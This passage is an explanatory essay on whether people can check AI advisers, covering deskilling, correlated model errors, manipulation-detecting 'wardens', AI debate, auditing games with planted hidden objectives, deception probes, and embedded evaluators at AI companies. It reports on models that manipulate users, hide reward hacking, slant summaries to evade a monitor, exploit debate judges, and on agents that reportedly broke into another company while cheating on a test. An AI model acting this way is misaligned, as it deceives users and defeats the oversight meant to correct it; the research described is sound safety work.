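Liu and colleagues raise another difficulty with the comparison. A pupil who hands fractions over to a machine may lose more than fractions, because she needs to understand them before she can learn algebra. Similarly, a junior official who never reads a trial may later struggle to judge a whole body of evidence, even if no one asks her to summarise a single trial again.

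### Ways to keep the skill

One remedy is for the minister to make a provisional decision before she sees the advice. This gives her practice and leaves a record of what she thought unaided. It may not stop the adviser from steering her: in the budget experiment described earlier, every participant proposed a split before talking to the chatbot, and people still moved towards its side. But the researchers needed those proposals to measure how far each person had moved. The minister could track her own changes of mind in the same way over fifty decisions. If they nearly always favour one kind of programme, she has reason to investigate, although good advice could also be correcting a bias of her own.

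Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, as a topic for future colonoscopy studies. There is better evidence for the related idea of having the AI help people with their own attempt instead of giving them an answer. The GPT Tutor result is the strongest evidence because it comes from a randomised comparison. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had used the AI for hints later solved 76% of problems on their own, about the same as the control group, while those who said they had used it for answers solved 65%. This result is only suggestive because participants chose how to use the AI.

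Results from other recent trials of AI as a coach are encouraging. In one trial of 968 people, described in the review of skill formation, participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that immediate gains were 0.56 standard deviations larger with an assistant designed for learning than with an ordinary one, though the confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.05. The learning assistant was not clearly better than an AI system acting as a teacher.

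These results concern people who are trying to learn, and a minister with a week to decide doesn't want hints. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with access to the AI used it mainly for answers. Because the temptation to take the answer is strong, Liu and colleagues expect hint-giving assistants to help only slightly. The ministry could instead use AI for full answers in urgent decisions and for coaching in scheduled training. The coach should then be a different system from the adviser, or use cases with known answers. Otherwise staff would learn what a balanced briefing looks like from the same system whose briefings they need to check.

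Regular unaided practice may not be enough to preserve people's skills. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without the tool after it arrived, but their unaided performance apparently still fell. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma when working unaided usually gets no feedback. The minister's staff may learn more from checking ten old briefings with known flaws, then comparing their findings with the answers, than from checking a hundred new ones that nobody marks.

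Periodic tests without the adviser can show whether a skill is disappearing, though they don't preserve it. An outside expert could plant a slant in some of the test briefings. If the share of slanted briefings that staff caught fell from 30% to 10%, using about 62 of them in each round would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent judgements. Ten people could do this by judging six or seven slanted briefings each per round. To have the same chance of detecting a smaller fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the ministry would need more than 800 in each round.

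Scores could also fall between two rounds because the later test was harder, so the ministry needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI. It should choose that group by lot rather than ask for volunteers. In the second fractions experiment, the 37 people who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Since both groups worked without AI, the people who chose to do so were probably more able or more determined. If the ministry compared its AI users with volunteers like these, it would mistake part of this difference for deskilling.

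The ministry should run the first round before it adopts the adviser. The Polish centres had records from before their tool arrived. Without those records, Budzyń and colleagues would have seen only that doctors did better with the tool on. A comparison group will also be harder to set up later. In ten years, many new recruits will have used AI throughout school and university, so keeping some of them away from the adviser at work won't show how well they would have read a trial if they had learned without AI.

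## Can other AI systems do the checking?

If the minister's staff can't judge a briefing well, another AI system might be able to. The minister could put the same question to a second AI adviser and compare the answers. She could give the briefing to a critic, an AI system whose job is to look for faults. Or she could have two systems argue for different programmes and decide which made the better case.

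### Why two advisers can agree and both be wrong

Suppose each of two advisers slants 10% of its answers, always towards screening. If their slants are independent, they both slant the same answer 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their slants have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if the advisers always slant the same answers), the share that both slant is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the probability that both advisers slant an answer is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. When the first adviser slants an answer, an independent second adviser will give a straight one 90% of the time, and the minister will see that they disagree. At a correlation of 0.6, she will see a disagreement only 36% of the time.

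Researchers have measured how often language models share wrong answers, which is easier than measuring shared slants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would have produced about 13%, and 60% of the time on the other. These percentages are not correlation coefficients, so they can't be used in the formula above. More accurate models made more similar errors, so a ministry that buys better advisers may get ones that are less independent of each other.

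Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine in ten of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted.

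*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement between models depends partly on the questions, because one tempting wrong option can attract models that have little else in common. Whatever the cause, a second opinion that repeats the first one's error doesn't help the minister. Buying the second system from a different developer may not prevent shared errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of the errors they were most confident about.

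Advisers could share slants, such as the habit of quoting relative risks, for the same reasons. The minister will learn more when they disagree than when they agree, because her staff will at least know where to look. So she should read the dissenting answer instead of counting how many advisers agree.

### A critic that looks for faults

A critic has an easier job than an adviser, because it only has to point out something wrong. If it names a trial that the briefing leaves out, the staff can look the trial up.

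Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden", a second AI system that reads a user's conversation with an AI assistant and privately warns the user when it suspects manipulation. They had 120 people make decisions with an assistant, such as which of two candidates to hire or which of three funds to invest in. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a warden. The manipulative assistant achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden ran on a weaker model than the assistant.

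The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether the minister would gain from a warden depends on how often her adviser steers her. If it does so on a share s of her decisions, and all mistakes are equally costly, these figures suggest that the warden helps only if

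0.35s > 0.086(1 − s),

which means s must be above about 20%. In simulations where AI systems stood in for the people, the warden prevented fewer bad decisions and caused more, and the same calculation gives about 40%. The threshold would be lower if steering happened mainly on the most important decisions. Some of the false alarms also did little harm. In a task about giving an assistant access to files, for example, people who had a warden typically offered narrower access instead of refusing.

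Other help with checking has made no difference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into when checking its answer.

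People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored as well as either group.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A newer model might write a better list, but whatever causes any system to make a mistake may also stop it from suggesting where to look for that mistake.

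Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. On the experiment's factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. These teams may have done better simply because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A minister who did the same would defer to her adviser on the questions she can't check.

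### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate, which gives the critic an opponent. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system trained to win will learn that honesty is its best strategy, and its users may not need to hold a debate for every question.

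A debate doesn't have to cover every argument. Suppose one system recommends screening, and the other objects that the ministry has too few radiologists. If the first can show that a neighbouring region will lend some, it has answered the objection. Each side picks the point where it thinks the other is weakest, so a short exchange between strong opponents is evidence about the many arguments they didn't use.

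Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H that says yes or no. An adviser working alone can convince the judge of a claim q if there is some evidence x that makes H(q, x) say yes. With an opponent, x also has to survive every possible reply y, which logicians write as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

More rounds add more layers of "there is an argument such that, for every reply". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take too long to be practical.

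For example, suppose an adviser claims that nurse visits in 1,024 districts will cost 40 million in total, and an opponent knows that the figure is too low. The adviser must give a total for each half of the districts. The opponent picks a half whose total is wrong, the adviser splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten rounds they disagree about a single district, whose costs a clerk can check.

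This method works because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arises when the opponent can't. For example, a 100-step argument that nurse visits will make children healthier adults might contain one false step that looks as plausible as the rest, and neither debater can identify it. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but if it has to name the false step, it has a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The minister can't reject all long arguments, because some of them are sound.

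The 2018 proof allowed debaters unlimited computing power, and later theory has tried to make debate work with more realistic ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) outlines a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that needs much less computing power. One debater works through a line of reasoning and gives a probability for each step, and the other can stop it at any step and object. The judge then repeatedly consults human judgement on that step alone, and rules for the objector if the stated probability is too far off. An honest debater defending a true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does.

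The proof assumes that small errors in the steps have only a limited effect on the conclusion, an assumption that may not hold for a thirty-year forecast. The objector also has to find the bad step. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another protocol to address obfuscated arguments, but these results concern idealised debaters and judges. Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true arguments to present and how to frame them.

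Irving and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The debaters need to be about equally capable, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Some conclusions also depend on many pieces of weak evidence taken together, while a debate follows one line of argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing between two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. The minister's choice is more like choosing an immigration policy than solving an equation.

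### What happened when people judged debates

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers to reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate there. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

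Both situations apply to the minister. Her debaters can quote published trials that she hasn't read, but they can't settle the moral side of her choice by quoting a text.

More recent experiments have tested debate on subjects where people hold mistaken beliefs or lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the participants were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

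| Subject | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, when the single adviser argued against a correct answer, people abandoned that answer about half the time. Debate protected people with mainstream views the most. For sceptics, its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant.

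Some of the apparently larger gain in the science experiment may only have made up for an unlucky start. Guessing would have given 50%, and the debate group started below that and finished less than eight points above it. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

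An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. It is a fair stand-in for an adviser whose preferences have nothing to do with the truth, but an ordinary adviser is right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people judging with such a method had beaten people who simply consulted a leading model free to choose its own answer.

Debaters can also exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one of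 six AI judges, so a debater's first attempt might work less well. But a debater trained to win could find better tricks.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick. These people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This result is more encouraging than the budget experiment, where people who noticed the chatbot's bias moved about as far as those who didn't. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

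Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two of the four stories, so those two may simply have been easier. The minister can guard against an order effect by holding each debate twice, swapping who speaks first.

She could also let an AI system judge the debate, but the results for AI judges are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Among human judges, combining several judges through weighted voting gave the best result, a rise in accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

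### Is manipulation easier than defence?

In 2018, Dai gave a reason to expect attackers to win this contest. An attacker training an AI system to manipulate people can easily measure success by checking whether the target accepted the view or did what the attacker wanted. To train a defending system, someone must first work out how to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear way to do that.

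An attacker can measure persuasion with a simple scale. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and a developer could reward a model for every point it moves that rating. The minister could not use any similar scale to judge whether a paragraph about winter deaths is an appeal to fear or the most important fact in the briefing.

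One defence is to block all outside messages. Dai thought people who are certain of their values would lose little by this, but people who are still working out what is right need to hear others' arguments, and so have to stay exposed.

The warden experiment is a partial reply. A model with instructions but no special training more than halved the manipulator's success, and nobody had to define manipulation exactly. But the warden protected people least in the hiring task, where it also confused honest discussion with steering, as Dai would have expected. The manipulator also had not been trained against the warden. A developer could train it this way by rewarding it for changing people's decisions while the warden stayed silent, both of which are easy to measure.

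Debate is meant to give the defender a measurable goal of its own, winning by exposing the other side's lies. Whether this favours the truth depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

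*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, instead of asking the judge who was more convincing. If two advisers disagree about screening because only one of them counts a particular trial, the minister's staff can read that trial. This avoids Dai's problem when the disagreement can be reduced to a point the staff can check.

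### Who checks the checker?

An AI critic is another AI system whose honesty the minister can't verify. If she has to verify each checker before using its work, she will need another checker to verify that one, and so on without end.

She can escape this regress when a checker's output is easier to verify than the checker itself. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. Similarly, if a checker says that the briefing gets one district's costs wrong, a clerk can check that claim against the bill without knowing whether the checker is honest.

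On questions like this, one honest critic among several can be enough, even if the minister doesn't know which one it is, as long as it can find the fault and her staff can recognise the fault when they see it. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of being honest. If their honesty is independent, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five come from the same training process and are either all honest or all dishonest, that chance is still 50%.

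Dishonest critics can also waste the staff's time. If four dishonest critics each raise ten plausible but false objections, and the honest critic raises one true objection, the staff have 41 to investigate. The ministry could limit each critic to its three best objections and stop using critics whose objections repeatedly prove false.

A chain of checkers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of five links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of such chains that tested four kinds of oversight in games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

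The regress returns when the staff can't confirm an objection. If one critic says the briefing gives too little weight to a death at sixty and another says it gives too much, the staff can't look up the answer. The minister would have to know which critic to trust, either from her own moral judgement or from outside evidence about the critics, such as a test of their internals.

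## Can auditors test the model for the people who rely on it?

An auditor can test an adviser or a critic in ways the minister can't. Within a week, an auditor could ask the model thousands of questions, including counterfactual tests. If the developer allows it, the auditor can also read the training data, compare one version of the model with the next, and examine its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

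Some of this bears on questions that nobody could settle by reading the briefing. For example, an auditor who can see which answers the developer rewarded has a way to tell whether the adviser learned to give good reasons or only to convince its readers. That distinction is what matters in Klenk's account of manipulation.

An audit can reassure people who rely on a model only if the auditor would probably have found a slant if there were one. An auditor's ability to find slants is hard to measure on ordinary models, because nobody has a full list of their slants to check the auditor's findings against. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

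### Searching for a planted behaviour

In Anthropic's auditing game of 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and hide this. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. That is encouraging, but the game involved only one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

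AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI investigator, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. Several of the behaviours are biases that would worry a minister. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was sceptical whenever users discussed a specific AI law. Others agreed with users who were wrong, or wrote summaries that promoted themselves.

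The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write a user's message, many prompts | 53.2% |
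| Writing the first words of the model's answer, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best rows, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator neglected them. For example, the investigator never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

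An indirect technique can reveal a bias that questions miss. In one case, researchers planted favouritism in a model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. An investigator that only chatted with the model rarely noticed, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. But when the model had to write a user's message itself, it repeatedly wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been planted.

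Tools that read the model's internals helped less than one might expect. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, and on one version of these, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can put names to, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the batch-prompting techniques reached 15 without looking inside at all. (In a different game, where models deliberately underperformed on tests, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that outside access alone was not enough to identify them.)

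Adjusting activations towards honesty worked worse than using no tool. It often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. So the minister shouldn't put much weight on a confession that an auditor obtains this way.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the investigator averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Narrow or rarely triggered behaviours are generally harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group future models will resemble.

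The investigator sometimes had the evidence but misinterpreted it. One model's replies grew increasingly excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, which is then easy to test.

This is useful to the minister because she can tell an auditor what to look for, such as a preference for screening over vaccination, or for programmes that show results before an election. Without such hypotheses, the auditor would face the enormous task of looking for any slant on any subject. The minister's baseline, with its list of details that shouldn't matter, would make good instructions for the auditor.

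### How much is a clean report worth?

Suppose the minister sees a 10% chance that her adviser has a hidden slant. An auditor would find it 58% of the time, the best rate in the table, and never reports a slant that isn't there. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability of a slant falls to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If the slant is as hard to find as the hardest group of behaviours, which auditors found 22.2% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

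The assumption about false alarms is generous. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and a run could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses. The results therefore don't show how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

A real audit could do better than these figures, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, each run was short, and a human team would have more time and judgement. But real slants may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which leaves traces that researchers can read fairly easily. A slant picked up gradually from millions of ordinary sources might leave no such trace.

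### Can an auditor see whether the model is lying?

Reading activations would be much more useful if it showed directly whether the adviser believed what it wrote. A deception probe is one way to attempt this. Researchers collect activations from answers they consider honest and answers they consider deceptive, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can then score new answers.

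To test a probe, researchers need answers that they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have them. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be reasoning about what its owner believes, or may have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes tactics with a sceptical owner.

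A language model raises the same doubt and two others. Researchers often get deceptive answers by putting a model in a story that encourages deceit, so it may be playing a part rather than trying to fool anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If researchers give the adviser a file stating that last winter's vaccine failed, and it then advises against the drive, it may be answering honestly from that evidence even though it gives the opposite advice without the file.

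Smith and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the example that matters most to the minister. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it read the summaries and made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically.

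The minister would call those summaries slanted, whatever went on inside the model. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag them, because they suspect the model had learned a reflex and had no plan to conceal anything. They also exclude flattery, because developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train it away. Even a perfect deception detector could therefore fail to flag a briefing that the model had slanted badly out of habit.

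Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage of examples, and think that each would help but none is enough alone. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motives. This is closer to what the minister wants, but it still requires knowing what the model believes, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers could also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but perhaps not for later ones. Another option is to make a model deceptive on purpose, though it is just as hard to establish what such a model believes. Researchers could also collect cases from ordinary use, or train probes on simple lies and hope that these also catch complicated ones, as has happened with many other tasks in machine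 learning.

Researchers can estimate a probe's false-alarm rate from ordinary answers, most of which are presumably honest, but they can't estimate how often it catches strategic lies without confirmed examples. That catch rate affects how much the minister can rely on an answer that raises no alarm. Suppose the probe raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and the minister initially sees a 10% chance that a particular answer is deceptive. If the probe raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 1% if it catches 90% of strategic lies, but only to about 9% if it catches 10%.

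### Who is looking inside the companies?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing is too late and too shallow. It points out that serious harm can happen while a company is still using a model internally, and that much depends on the company's own procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would undermine any audit that relies on questions alone.

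Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. The companies have since carried out this promise in quite different ways.

Anthropic has gone further and begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

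A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Their aim, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

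The remaining assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, and with some of OpenAI's unpublished tests. Transluce says this is not employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee will see the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

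NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their work valuable, but agrees that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

Governments have begun to regulate the auditors themselves. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that California passed in September. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law, although the governor has ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity.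 Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, but an audit may reduce a company's liability for harm. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a separate law that does require audits, but it concerns the safety of children who use companion chatbots.

### Does anyone audit for slant?

None of these programmes, as announced, is designed to test whether ordinary advice favours one outcome. Apollo Research is looking for models that work against their developers, and an adviser that habitually quotes relative risks is not doing that. An audit under the Californian laws would cover slanted advice only if another state law prohibited it. Transluce comes closest, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture both deception and manipulation. But a briefing that described vaccination without enthusiasm could still pass a good manipulation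 test if the test covered only pressure or false claims.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Evaluators with limited staff will understandably look first at systems that do such things. For now, the political-bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 are closer to what the minister needs, but each company designed and ran its own tests.

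An outside auditor could fill this gap more easily than some of the other gaps. Counterfactual tests require only a large number of the model's answers. The best tools in AuditBench worked without access to the model's activations, though these tools need more control over the conversation than a public chat window gives. Several health ministries could share the cost of an audit covering the kinds of decisions they all face, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a slant, and they won't agree on some questions.

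### Trusting the auditor

The minister now depends on the auditor's honesty and skill, and much of what Goldman wrote about choosing experts applies. She can ask who pays the auditor. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic funds this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

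She can also ask who decides what the auditor sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest too. Restrictions like these do less damage if the auditor can describe them, because readers can then at least see where evidence is missing. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, for example, Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

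Auditors face limits even when a company cooperates. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The auditors were therefore relying on AI whose work also needed checking. They could check the agents' reported findings against the transcripts, but they couldn't check for everything the agents had overlooked.

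### Is the audited model the one that answers?

Even a flawless audit is evidence only about the system the auditor tested. The minister's adviser is a model and a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message. It may also have a search tool and a collection of files. The ministry's supplier can change the prompt, the tool or the files without changing the model.

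Instructions alone can turn a neutral adviser into a persuader, as they did in the book experiment. An auditor who tested those chatbots only with instructions to describe every book neutrally could have given all five models a good report.

Developers also update the models themselves. An auditor with access to both versions can look for what changed, which is easier than searching a new model from scratch. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent worked out what the training had been about much more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. The minister can't make this comparison herself, but she can require her supplier to announce updates and have an auditor make it.

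Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her system differs too much from the audited one for the audit to be evidence about it. The clean report that lowered her estimate from 10% to 4.5% now lowers it only to 0.7 × 4.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 6%.

Her staff can reduce this doubt without access to the model's internals. The auditor gives them a set of test questions and a record of the audited system's answers, and they put the same questions to the system they use. If the audited system recommended screening in 50% of cases and theirs does so in 60%, about 390 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the answers are independent. Like the ministry's own test cases, these questions have to stay unpublished. They should also resemble the decision the minister faces, since a test on other subjects would probably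 miss an update that changed only the advice on children's health.

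## Is this the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge?

An audit checks the adviser for slants from the outside. It would be simpler to train the adviser to tell the minister everything it knows that bears on her decision, including what it knows about its own briefing. But developers can only reward answers they can judge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows despite this limit.

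*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using a story about a diamond.

### The diamond and the camera

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted result.

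Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, so the video would still show a diamond after the real one was gone. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video unless its calculations took the swap into account. The system therefore contains the information people need, but they have no way to get it out.

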